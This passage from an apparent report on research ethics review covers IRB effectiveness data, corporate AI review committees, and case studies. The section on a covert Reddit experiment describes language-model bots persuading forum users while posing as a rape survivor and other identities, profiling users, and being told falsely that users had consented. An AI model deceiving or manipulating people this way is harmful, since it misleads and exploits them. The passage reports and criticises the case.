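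These figures may understate how much the boards considered risks, because a member who read the protocol beforehand and found the risks acceptable may have seen no reason to raise them in the meeting. The 88 percent figure may instead overstate the boards' effect, because it counts a reworded sentence the same as a newly disclosed danger. Nobody followed the participants to see whether the new forms helped them decide. The ten institutions were also large medical ones, whose boards may behave differently from a college board that mostly reviews surveys.

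Consent forms can matter a great deal, though. GAO describes SUPPORT, a trial that ran at 22 US sites between 2004 and 2009 and randomly assigned premature babies to a lower or a higher range of oxygen levels. Both ranges were within accepted guidelines. Babies in the lower range had less of an eye disorder that can cause blindness, but significantly more of them died. In 2013 OHRP, the federal oversight office, determined that the consent forms approved by the lead site's board had left out these foreseeable risks. It then suspended enforcement until it could write guidance on which risks count as foreseeable, and the guidance was still unfinished in January 2023. Without a settled standard for which risks are foreseeable, researchers will struggle to score boards on whether they noticed them.

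### What inspectors find

The US government does not inspect review boards often. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, the FDA carried out 1,599 inspections and OHRP carried out 88, according to GAO. More than 1,600 US organisations run boards that review HHS-supported research, so at that pace OHRP would take about 200 years to inspect each organisation once.

The FDA put only 4 percent of its inspections in its most serious category, while OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 42 percent of its inspections, and in 52 percent of those that did not start from a specific allegation. Part of the gap exists because the FDA figure leaves out lesser problems. OHRP also says that its inspections are more thorough, and its staff attend a board meeting. The FDA's 4 percent is therefore poor evidence that boards are doing well.

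Inspectors also tend to find what is easy to document. The most common faults cited in the FDA's letters to boards were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. OHRP found some more serious failures, such as boards approving a study without enough information about its risks.

GAO has run one direct test of whether boards detect risks. In 2009 it reported that it had sent a protocol for testing a fictitious medical device to three independent boards, which review studies for a fee and belong to no university or hospital. The one board that approved it stopped taking new FDA-regulated studies and later closed. Three boards are far too few to estimate how often boards miss a risk, but the method is sound, and repeating it with 100 boards would produce a better estimate than decades of studies of review times have.

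Some investigations start only after someone has been hurt. One began when a participant in a depression study at the New York State Psychiatric Institute died by suicide, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. OHRP found failures in how the institute's board reviewed research in general. The investigation took up most of the time of OHRP's compliance division, which had three or four staff by GAO's count.

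### The search for a better measure since 2023

GAO recommended that HHS bring experts together to work out how to measure whether boards protect people. It was at least the third such recommendation from a federal body since 1998. HHS had considered a national database of injuries to research subjects when it revised the Common Rule, but dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that it would allow fair comparisons.

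SACHRP (2023), the committee that advised the HHS secretary on research with human subjects, gave the first formal answer. It suggested defining a good board as one whose trained, well-supported members deliberate carefully in ways that promote protection, without overburdening researchers. This definition covers how a board works, so a board could meet it without making research participants any better off. SACHRP acknowledged the problem. It recommended more inspections, accreditation and training in the short term, but called them proxies and asked for grants to develop something better. It also warned that compulsory accreditation would probably force many small boards to close.

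At the 2024 webinar that OHRP and FDA held in response to GAO, Luke Gelinas proposed judging boards by whether their decisions were justified given the information they had. Auditors could do this from existing records and would not blame a board for bad luck, but they would also excuse a board that never asked an obvious question. Laura Stark, who has observed three boards at work, added that a board often follows its own past decisions. Two boards that disagree about the same protocol may each be consistent with their own past decisions.

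The FDA made more concrete progress with inspections. In 2024 it told GAO that independent boards reviewed about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years. Inspecting all boards that often would take more than 300 inspections a year, three times what the agency can manage. GAO's latest updates, also from 2024, list the recommendation on effectiveness as partly addressed.

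Since then the government has lost many of the people who were doing this work. HHS terminated SACHRP on March 31, 2025. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that OHRP shrank to about 10 staff that spring, compared with about 40 at full strength. In July the government dismissed OHRP's director, Molly Klote, who had held the job for six months. According to *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025), she had just arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for someone to study provisions of the revised Common Rule.

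### Protection against delay

Because nobody has measured how well boards protect participants, people argue about their value from history and cost. Defenders cite the Tuskegee study, which a modern board is hard to imagine approving. But medical norms, the law and patients' expectations have also changed since it ended in 1972, and nobody can say how much of the improvement boards caused. Serious failures have also happened under board supervision. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial without having been fully told of its known risks.

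Defenders can also point out that boards alter many protocols before approving them. The study by Lidz and colleagues supports this, but it can't show how many of the changes prevented harm.

Critics, including the law professor Carl Schneider and the physician Simon Whitney, point to the research that boards delay or stop. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argues that a board has much more to fear from approving a bad study than from delaying a good one. Between 1998 and 2002, HHS suspended or restricted research at eight major hospitals and universities over their boards' procedures, and universities responded by hiring compliance staff. Boards face no comparable penalty for being slow. In one case that IFP collected, a rare-disease study that used only stored samples waited two and a half years for approval. The university required the researchers to have its staff writer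 prepare the application, and the first draft alone took six months. IFP chose this case to support its argument, and the delay came from the university's procedures, which the Common Rule does not require.

The most dramatic estimate concerns ISIS-2, a trial of heart attack treatments published in 1988. IFP cites a calculation that delays to the trial caused several thousand deaths. The basic arithmetic of such estimates is simple:

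deaths from delay = patients per year × reduction in the risk of death × years of delay.

With invented figures of 200,000 patients a year, a reduction of 3 percentage points and a delay of six months, the formula gives 3,000 deaths. Every term is open to question. Boards may have caused only part of the delay, since trials also wait for money and staff. The choice of trial affects the estimate even more. ISIS-2 is famous because the treatments worked, and delaying a trial of a useless drug would add no deaths to the estimate. If only one delayed trial in ten found a benefit that large and the rest found nothing, the average would be 300 deaths per trial. The formula also leaves out any deaths that review prevented. IFP says the true toll is impossible to assess precisely.

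Approval time is easier to measure than protection. In INVESTED, a trial of flu vaccines for heart patients, hospitals that handed their review to a single central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days otherwise. The saving is plausible, but IFP does not make clear which sites formed the slower group, and hospitals willing to give up their own review may be faster in general. Some hospitals that used the central board still repeated parts of the review themselves. The others may have saved time without losing any protection, but nobody measured protection in either group.

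IFP would let researchers choose any qualified board, so boards would have to compete on speed, clarity and rigour. A board outside the university would also be freer to refuse a powerful professor. But researchers would have a strong incentive to pick a lenient board, as in Hamman's delegation experiments. There is a small warning sign in the FDA's inspections, where 7 percent of those at independent boards ended in the most serious category, compared with 4 percent overall. Neither side can put a number on the benefit, which is a better reason to run the randomised trials or long-term comparisons that *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* proposed in 2015 than to abolish boards or copy them.

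### Why boards see so little machine learning research

Review boards can affect only the studies within their scope, and the Common Rule leaves out much of machine learning. It covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Separate FDA rules cover clinical tests of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. A university may choose to apply the Common Rule to all its research, but a company that trains a face recognition model with its own money is normally outside both sets of rules.

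To fall under the Common Rule, research must also involve a human subject, defined as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through interaction or intervention, or whose identifiable private information the researcher handles. Information is private if people gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it to stay confidential, as with a medical record, or if it concerns behaviour in a setting where they could expect nobody to be recording.

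In the face project, the team never contacts the two million people, so only private information could make them human subjects. A portrait that someone posted on an open web page is probably not private, though this is less clear for a picture that a friend posted without asking. Even if the board counted the photographs as private, the Common Rule exempts research on existing identifiable information that is publicly available, so the study would go ahead without the board weighing its risks.

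Removing identifying details can have the same effect. If a hospital does this to its scans before the team receives them, and the team cannot readily work out who the patients are, the research does not count as involving human subjects. The rule was written to protect people from researchers who know who they are. It does much less to protect people whom a later user identifies by combining datasets, or groups that the finished model harms.

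It is harder to decide whether crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, count as human subjects. Researchers clearly interact with them, but the information collected also has to be *about* them. A worker who marks whether a photograph shows a smile provides information about the photograph. If researchers ask workers which jokes are offensive and then compare the answers of older and younger workers, they are studying the workers. Many projects fall in between, such as those that collect people's preferences between two chatbot answers to train a model. Labelling violent images for a week could harm a worker whatever the researchers plan to do with the labels, yet whether a board reviews the work may depend on that plan.

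Authors also report their IRB status inconsistently. The NeurIPS checklist has a question on whether a paper describes the risks to participants and any IRB approval. Three papers from 2026 have three different answers to it, although no board had approved any of the studies.

| Paper | Human involvement | Answer | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) | Two unpaid labmates assessed model outputs | Not applicable | The authors considered review unnecessary |
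| *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) | One author relabelled public data | No | The authors recruited no participants |
| *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) | Doctors chose between treatment recommendations | Yes | A Harvard board ruled that it was not human subjects research |

All three studies look harmless, and their authors may well have been right about the rules. But counting "yes" answers as approvals would overstate how often boards weigh the risks of machine learning research, because a ruling that a study is not human subjects research means only that the board has no jurisdiction. A conference reviewer who sees such a ruling in a paper can easily mistake it for ethical clearance and assume that somebody has already checked the risks.

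The checklist also tells authors to follow the rules of their own institution and country, which differ widely. In *Composition and capacity of Institutional Review Boards, and challenges experienced by members*, members of boards in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, said they reviewed everything from laboratory work and student theses to social science and evaluations of medical devices. One member said that their board sent clinical trials to a national committee for confirmation. A board that reviews so many kinds of research may have nobody who can judge a machine learning protocol. A start-up or an independent researcher may have no board and would have to pay an outside one. If conferences required approval for every paper that involves people, they would burden these authors most, whatever the risks of their work.

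Even a board with jurisdiction and expertise could not weigh the long-range effects of the face model, because section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule excludes them. The limit sensibly keeps a board from blocking a study of, say, welfare payments because members dislike what politicians might do with the results. It excludes little of the danger in a medical trial, which is mostly to the people enrolled, but the danger from a face recognition model is mostly to people who were never in the study. Changing the rule would let boards consider those people, but members who often leave a study's own risks and benefits undiscussed would also have to predict how strangers will use software.

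### Language models as assistants to boards

Because boards spend so much effort on documents, some researchers have tested whether language models could do some of the checking. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, had two OpenAI models extract information from Japanese research protocols and consent forms. GPT-4o, the better of the two, reached 80 percent agreement on the objectives of the research and 100 percent on the study design. This was a pilot, and it tested whether the models could find what the documents said about risks and benefits, which is much easier than deciding whether the risks were acceptable.

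*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot on the participant information sheets from six clinical trial applications. Each system answered 32 standard questions about whether a sheet followed the guidance of the Health Research Authority, which oversees research ethics review in England. Two reviewers scored the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Claude was the most accurate and found the most departures from the guidance. The study shows that the idea works in principle, but six applications are too few to show how often a model would miss something important.

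In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026) applied GPT-4 to a narrower question, whether trial participants' consent allows others to reuse their data. Machine learning teams that want old medical records often face this question. Most of the researchers work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, and a company that wants to reuse data has an interest in a tool that finds permission. The main error to watch for is therefore the model finding permission in a form that doesn't give it.

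All the models in these tests are now old, and current ones would probably do better. The choice of task is a more important limit. Boards already ask for changes to nearly nine in ten consent forms, so a tool that finds more faults in the forms would add to the work they do most thoroughly. In *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, Celina Zhao (2025) quotes supporters who hope that models will catch errors and omissions and leave members more time for the difficult ethical questions. Critics worry that members will rely on the models too much, and that commercial boards will put efficiency first. Either could happen, and we cannot tell which from the accuracy figures, but we could find out by adapting GAO's earlier method. Researchers could plant a serious flaw in the design of an invented study, give some boards an automated report that lists no problems with its paperwork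 and others no report, and compare how many in each group find the flaw.

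## Interviews and published reports on company review committees

Companies not covered by the IRB rules decide for themselves whether anyone outside the project team reviews their work. Some publish descriptions of their committees and the number of reviews they hold, but researchers have had to interview the people involved to find out whether engineers listen to the reviewers.

### How Microsoft reviews its projects

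Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes two levels of review before release. For a generative AI product, an employee first answers a few factual questions, and software then sends the team the requirements for the product's level of risk. Projects that could have more serious effects go to specialists on the Sensitive Uses team.

Microsoft requires this second review for any project whose foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. It also reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, because of what the agent can do on its own, although none of the three criteria mentions agents. Teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of any sensitive use, according to Microsoft's entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima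 AI Reporting Framework*. The office also keeps a list of restricted uses, which have their own limits.

The Sensitive Uses team includes engineers, lawyers, social scientists and security specialists, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). For complex cases, it can consult a panel of colleagues with expertise in areas such as human rights and privacy. The company's president and chief technology officer lead a Responsible AI Council that oversees the team. Its members are vice presidents from engineering, sales and other divisions, so the executives who oversee the review are also responsible for the products under review.

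Review ends with requirements for the project team. The clearest example is Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiology report. One risk was that a draft would include claims the radiologist's findings did not support. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the team left the feature off by default and made a radiologist approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record. This changed the product, though we don't know what the team would have done without the review.

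Other improvements in Microsoft's case studies are weaker evidence for review. The developers of an image generator found in testing that it could include children in pictures when the user had not asked for any. They made the filter stricter and accepted that it would wrongly block more images. This was sensible, but they seem to have found the problem themselves.

Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team also reviews some research. The company reported more cases involving scientific research in 2024 than in earlier years. In these cases, reviewers usually work out how someone could misuse the results and then design safeguards. Microsoft's example, a materials design tool called MatterGen, went ahead.

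The invented face project would probably qualify for review, since someone could foreseeably use the model to identify people at a protest. But the criteria concern what a system could do to people, and the two million people in the photographs object to how the team got its data. That question might fall to Microsoft's separate privacy review. The team would also have to foresee the harmful use and report it, much as applicants to Horizon 2020 had to declare their own ethical issues. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to this first step.

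### How Google reviews its launches

At Google, a launch triggers review. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves the release of models, while other experts review the many applications that use them. A separate council of senior managers and members of the parent company's board considers the long-term risks of very capable AI but only makes recommendations.

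The forum can therefore hold back a release. Google does not say in its description whether the forum can also stop research, who its members are, or how many launches it has delayed or refused.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, last updated in April 2026, covers the most severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks. It sets levels of capability at which a model could do great harm without safeguards. When Google launched Gemini 3, it published a report on how it had tested the model against these levels and why it considered the release safe. The report is more useful to outsiders than a count of reviews because they can dispute its reasoning.

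A company decides when to publish its safety reports. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. At a White House meeting in 2023, Google had promised to publish a report for every major public model more powerful than the existing ones.

### Counts without decisions

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases and nearly 2,500 generative AI cases. Its Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 cases since 2019, so the latest year's sensitive-use total was nearly double the earlier average of roughly 240 a year. Teams may have become more willing to report their projects, or Microsoft may be building more AI. More than 30 percent of the latest cases involved agents or other kinds of autonomy.

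Microsoft published these counts without saying how many projects its reviewers changed or refused. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that the company said it had declined to build and deploy certain applications. Microsoft's recent case studies describe products that later launched, and a company has little reason to publicize those that didn't.

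A count of refusals would be hard to interpret. If reviewers refused two projects out of 450, they might be willing to approve almost anything, or teams might have learned not to submit bad ideas. It would be more useful to know how many reviews added requirements and how many of those requirements teams had met by launch. Microsoft may already have much of this information, because in 2024 it introduced an internal tool that brings its responsible AI requirements together.

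Even the larger figure is ambiguous, because Microsoft variously describes the nearly 2,500 as reviews, cases that teams submitted, and releases that it assessed. If some submitted cases never became releases, the number of those cases would be worth publishing, since it would include any projects that review had stopped.

Google reports that one of its teams completed over 350 red-teaming exercises in 2025, in which staff attacked the company's own systems to look for faults. This figure also measures only activity, since an exercise might find nothing, or find a serious problem that the company decides not to fix.

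### Boards that can refuse and boards that can't

For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. They chose people who did technical or evaluation work rather than executives, because executives might know the policy but not the practice. Eight worked at organizations with a board that reviewed algorithms.

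| Sector | What the board reviews | Can it refuse? | How the organisation measures success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Projects according to risk | No | Not specified |
| Technology | Documentation | No | Undecided |
| Health | Everything | Yes, by majority vote | Approvals, and issues caught before deployment |
| Health | Documentation | Yes, by unanimous vote | Undecided |
| Health | Everything | Yes, the co-chairs decide | Registered tools, reviews and their outcomes |
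| Health | Projects whose developers ask | No | Not specified |
| Finance | Everything, according to risk | Yes, by consensus | Overdue problems |
| Finance | Everything, according to risk | Yes, by consensus | No public failures |

All five boards that could refuse a project were in health or finance, where regulators have long expected companies to document and check their work. The only board at a technology company could not refuse projects. The boards that look strongest are therefore in organisations quite unlike a machine learning laboratory.

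Hadley and colleagues conclude that boards are among the more effective ways for an organisation to govern AI, citing the many interviewees who used or wanted one. Only one of the eight boards counted problems caught before deployment, though two others wanted to start counting mistakes caught in review. No interviewee could say what number would count as success.

The interviews are more informative about what a board needs. Ten people said it should fit into the organisation's existing checks, such as a bank's risk management procedures, and six mentioned support from senior managers. The most common obstacle, which 13 people raised, was tension between responsible AI and profit. Seven said colleagues thought governance lost money by slowing development. One health organisation's full approval process could take over a year, while a finance interviewee said low-risk approvals could be almost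 instant. But two people, from finance and health care, said their organisations would not compromise on governance even when it was expensive.

As with IRBs, the harm that a board prevents is hard to count. One interviewee said that responsible AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs because the company judged them by measures meant for programmers.

Four organisations gave one person the power to approve algorithms, and three of them also had a board. Interviewees liked the speed and clear responsibility, but worried that one person would lack broad knowledge, have conflicts of interest or leave. They generally preferred a committee. Thompson proposed solving the problem of many hands by giving each overseer a precise duty, which a committee can also do. The health board's co-chairs make the final decision with advice from several kinds of expert, so two people are accountable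 for the result.

### When the policy exists only on paper

Sociologists use the term *decoupling* for a gap between an organisation's formal policies and what it does or achieves. Staff may ignore a policy, or follow it without achieving its purpose. In the face project, the first kind would occur if the company required a form that nobody filled in, and the second if everyone filled in the form but the photographs still went online.

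Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found decoupling in the technology industry. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Colleagues were usually friendly, and one interviewee said everyone was "happy to help". But the ethics staff rarely had the power to require anything, so they relied on persuasion and personal connections.

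Three features of the companies hindered ethics work. Product managers controlled time and money, and they resisted anything that might delay a launch. Companies rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets such as revenue or user activity, which ethical improvements seldom raised. One intern had to find proof that a harmful feature would cost the company more than restricting it would, but never saw any. Companies also reorganised their teams often, which broke up the relationships staff needed to persuade colleagues, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

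Objecting could be risky for employees. One man, whom the researchers call Dave, had started his company's AI ethics work. He left because he expected to be the one to discover a problem near a launch and have to become a whistleblower, with nothing to protect him. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

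A committee with formal authority could take some of this pressure off individuals, because objecting would be part of its job. Microsoft has also revised its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. But a formal route protects people, including committee members, only if they can use it without damaging their careers. Hadley's team heard about eight organisations with boards, and in five of them the members were volunteers with other work to do.

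### Do engineers hand over their judgment?

The interviews contain some evidence that engineers leave ethics to the ethics staff. Ali and colleagues heard that some product teams saw ethics as "somebody else's problem" and tried to pass all the work to those staff, even when only the product team understood the model. They also spoke to a director at a large technology company, who said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because each team had its own standards and the company reviewed its launches. He said ethical problems rarely came up. Academics had repeatedly criticised that company, and the part of it where he worked, for racial bias in its algorithms.

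Review committees don't seem to have caused this neglect. Most of Ali's interviewees worked where ethics review was informal or absent, so teams were passing ethical problems to colleagues who could not make them act. The director seems to have relied on the company's ordinary launch process, not on an ethics committee. These cases show that engineers can neglect ethics without a formal reviewer to rely on, but not whether adding one would make the neglect worse.

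When ethics staff gave engineers software for checking whether a model worked equally well for different groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and the staff often had no answer. The engineers may have wanted a number so that they could stop thinking about fairness, or they may have wanted help with a question that nobody had answered for them.

Interviews also suggest that people who build AI want review. Of the nine people in Hadley and colleagues' study whose organisations had no board, seven thought one would be promising. Only one rejected the idea, because the organisation was too small. A few of Ali's interviewees worked at companies where every project started with an impact assessment and sensitive ones went to a committee. They mostly approved, and one described the process as "checks and balances" that caught things people without the right skills would have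 missed. Others said that teams welcomed advice at the design stage but resented it just before a launch.

People can want a committee and still rely on it too much, though, and interviews alone can't show whether engineers do. Most of the people Ali's team interviewed were ethics staff, so their accounts of engineers are second-hand, and they probably remember the colleagues who ignored them better than those who quietly fixed problems.

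### Bringing the developers in

A company can also ask developers to make some ethical decisions themselves. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, tested this at a start-up that makes AI software for industry. Jarvers was its AI governance officer, and before the test most of the company's governance had been in his head and in documents few colleagues read.

In November 2025, eight members of the development team spent 90 minutes on 14 requirements that the researchers had drawn from the European Union's AI Act. The start-up's products were not in the law's high-risk category, but its managers wanted to prepare. The developers noted what they already did, suggested ways to meet each requirement, and charted their suggestions by effort and impact.

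The developers were keenest on requirements that helped users or themselves. The law's logging rule, for example, matched their own wish to trace errors that customers reported, and the company set up a logging system. To meet the requirement to tell users when they were dealing with AI, they only had to document what the product already did. But the developers saw little value in formal risk management and technical documentation, which they thought served auditors. They already looked for risks while testing and fixing code, and the official process seemed unrelated to that work.

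One participant wrote afterwards that governance now seemed "less like a necessary evil". Six of the eight wanted developers to help put the rules into practice, and four of these also wanted them to share in the decisions. Still, seven agreed that governance competed with product improvement for time and resources. The researchers followed the results for only eight weeks, and the participants gave their opinions to a colleague whose job was governance. An outside researcher helped run the session, which reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it.

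The workshop worked best where acting ethically also improved the product. In the face project, asking two million strangers for consent would help neither the developers nor the model's users, so a team that ranked its own priorities would probably put it near the bottom. Someone other than the developers needs to insist on duties like that, even if developers are better than any committee at working out how to carry them out. Final responsibility at the start-up also stayed with the governance officer, so the workshop is better seen as an addition to review than a replacement.

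### Who agreed to talk

Ali's team contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of those who declined mentioned confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, so the most secretive companies are probably missing. Hadley's team got 17 interviews from 35 people, but recruited partly at a conference on fairness and through interviewees' contacts, so its participants probably care more about ethics than most engineers do. People with bad experiences may have been more eager to talk or more afraid to, so it is hard to tell which way the samples are biased.

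Each of Hadley's boards is also known only through one employee's account, and that employee might not know how often managers overruled the board or how many teams avoided it.

Neither the interviews nor the published counts cover projects that never reached a committee, and there may be many of these. Ali and colleagues separately asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about AI ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few for an estimate, but a manager who doesn't know that reviewers exist is unlikely to send them a project.

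Companies could look for missing projects more easily than conferences can look for missed papers. Microsoft keeps inventories of its AI models and services, which it could compare with its list of reviews. It could also have specialists examine a random sample of the projects that went through only the first, automated step. These checks would show how often teams misjudge the risk of their own products. They would still miss research that a team published only as a paper or dataset, as the face team might.

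## Case reports of reviews that worked and reviews that failed

Confidentiality keeps most people from describing how a particular review went, but in five well-known cases the two sides argued or explained themselves in public, so outsiders can follow what the reviewers said and what the team did next. Three questions apply to each case: did anyone notice the risk before the work went ahead, could the reviewers stop the work, and did the team treat review as settling the matter? Four of the cases concern research, and the fifth a product, a police drone.

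### A covert AI experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team with ties to the University of Zurich used language models to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum. Members post an opinion they are willing to reconsider and award a point, called a delta, to anyone whose reply changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers did not tell members or the volunteer moderators about the experiment. For some posts, they also had a model guess the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

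The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reports that 17 percent of the ordinary AI comments earned a delta, compared with 18 percent of the AI comments that used the guessed personal details and 3 percent of human replies. The confidence intervals for the two kinds of AI comment overlap almost completely, so using the guessed details, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no measurable difference.

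The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024, seven months before the experiment began. According to the university's statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. So the committee noticed the lack of consent and the rule-breaking, which later caused most of the outcry. But its advice was not legally binding, and the team went ahead.

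The researchers defended themselves in comments on the forum, which Ho (2025) quotes at length in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. They said that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, so a study with consent could not show what malicious users of AI might achieve. They also said that the committee had reviewed and approved their approach and had "acknowledged that prior consent was impractical". In their summary, they also wrote that the committee approved the study.

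The two accounts are hard to reconcile. "As much as possible" leaves room for telling people only afterwards, and the university quoted only part of the committee's opinion, so the researchers may have had some basis for their view of consent. But they could not have fully complied with a ban on undisclosed AI comments, because they posted such comments. They presented the committee's advice as approval after partly ignoring it.

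The committee probably did not foresee all the identities the bots would claim. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments in which the bots claimed to be a survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them, and found that 43 percent claimed a personal identity. Many of those claims were presumably milder than posing as a rape survivor. The bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, said that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study could not count as low-risk, but that she might not have foreseen it either if she had sat on the committee.

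The plan may also have changed after the review. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the moderators said the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. If so, the committee advised on a milder study than the one that took place.

That left the researchers' own judgment as the only check, which was weak. They said that one of them had read every comment before posting it and that none advocated harmful positions. Yet one bot posted an argument that people born with severe disabilities should be killed, The Decoder reports. In their instructions to the model that profiled users, the researchers falsely stated that those users had given informed consent, and told the model not to worry about ethics. During the experiment, Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the team's 34 accounts within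 two weeks. Despite this warning, the team carried on with the other 13.

Afterwards it was unclear who was responsible for the decision, an example of Thompson's problem of many hands. The researchers pointed to the committee, and the university replied that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The university also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that it was therefore not responsible at all (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). Zurich's data protection commissioner did not know whether to investigate the university or the individuals. Nonetheless, the university told Retraction Watch that it had given the principal investigator a formal warning (*AI-Reddit study leader gets warning*, 2025).

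Publicity made the researchers reconsider after ethics review had not. They disclosed the experiment in March 2025 to the moderators, who complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that the study yielded important insights, that its risks were minimal and that suppressing it would be disproportionate, as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The researchers at first refused to apologise or withhold the paper, according to The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025).

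The moderators then told the forum's members about the study on April 26. Within days Reddit had threatened legal action and the researchers had decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers also apologised and promised never to use the data again. The committee announced that it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them.

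Hurst similarly thinks the researchers should have asked the moderators first, just as a researcher who wants to run a study in a school asks its administration. Asking might have ended the project, since the moderators said they would have refused. But the researchers could have used other methods. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything.

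### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of a widely used operating system. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, and developers known as maintainers decide whether to accept it. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could get security flaws past the maintainers. They sent three small patches that each fixed a minor bug but would also have introduced a more serious one.

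Nobody reviewed the ethics of the "hypocrite commit" study before the researchers sent out the patches. They did not ask the university's IRB because they did not think they were doing research on people. Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, explain that they went to the IRB only after people who had seen the paper's abstract suggested it. The IRB then decided that the study was not human research.

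Wu and Lu defended the experiment. As soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, they pointed out the flaw, asked the maintainer not to use the patch and supplied a correct one. They said that no flawed patch entered the kernel and that the project fixed three real bugs. They admitted that the experiment had wasted the maintainers' time, but said they had considered this beforehand and found no better method. They had kept each patch under five lines to limit the waste.

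They also cited the IRB's decision on whether this was research on people, and said they had an "exempt letter". The Common Rule treats an exemption and a finding of no human subjects as separate decisions, but neither would have required the board to consider whether the study needed the maintainers' consent.

The board's decision is debatable. Wu and Lu said that they had studied a process and collected no personal information, and the Common Rule does require information *about* a person. But the test depended on whether particular maintainers would notice a flaw. A group of security professionals and academics considered the developers human subjects, and said so in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, a letter to the chairs of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which had accepted the paper.

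Wu and Lu concluded "Do not trust ourselves on determining human research", and that they should always ask an IRB. This is sensible advice, but it would not have helped here. If they had asked in July 2020 and received the same answer, they could have sent the same patches with a letter from the board.

Anger among kernel developers peaked in April 2021, when another Minnesota researcher sent poor patches from a different project. *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021) describes the response. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer, prepared to undo 190 earlier changes from the university and listed 68 more for manual review. He told maintainers to reject patches from Minnesota addresses by default. Another developer said he was now less inclined to accept minor fixes from strangers. An IRB would have struggled to weigh this kind of harm even if it had taken the case,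 because the harm fell on a community and on colleagues who had nothing to do with the study.

The computer science department suspended the research and promised to investigate how the university had approved the method. The authors withdrew the paper, as the IEEE S&P (2021) program committee noted in its statement on the case. The department later apologised in the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). It called the study "ill-conceived" and said that there were only four such patches, sent in August 2020, one of which was valid. It insisted that researchers had sent all the others in good faith, so the developers had spent much of their extra checking on honest work. The kernel developer Kees Cook (2021) accepted the apology on the public mailing list and welcomed plans to mentor researchers.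 Hantke and colleagues recount that the episode also helped prompt security conferences to set up ethics committees.

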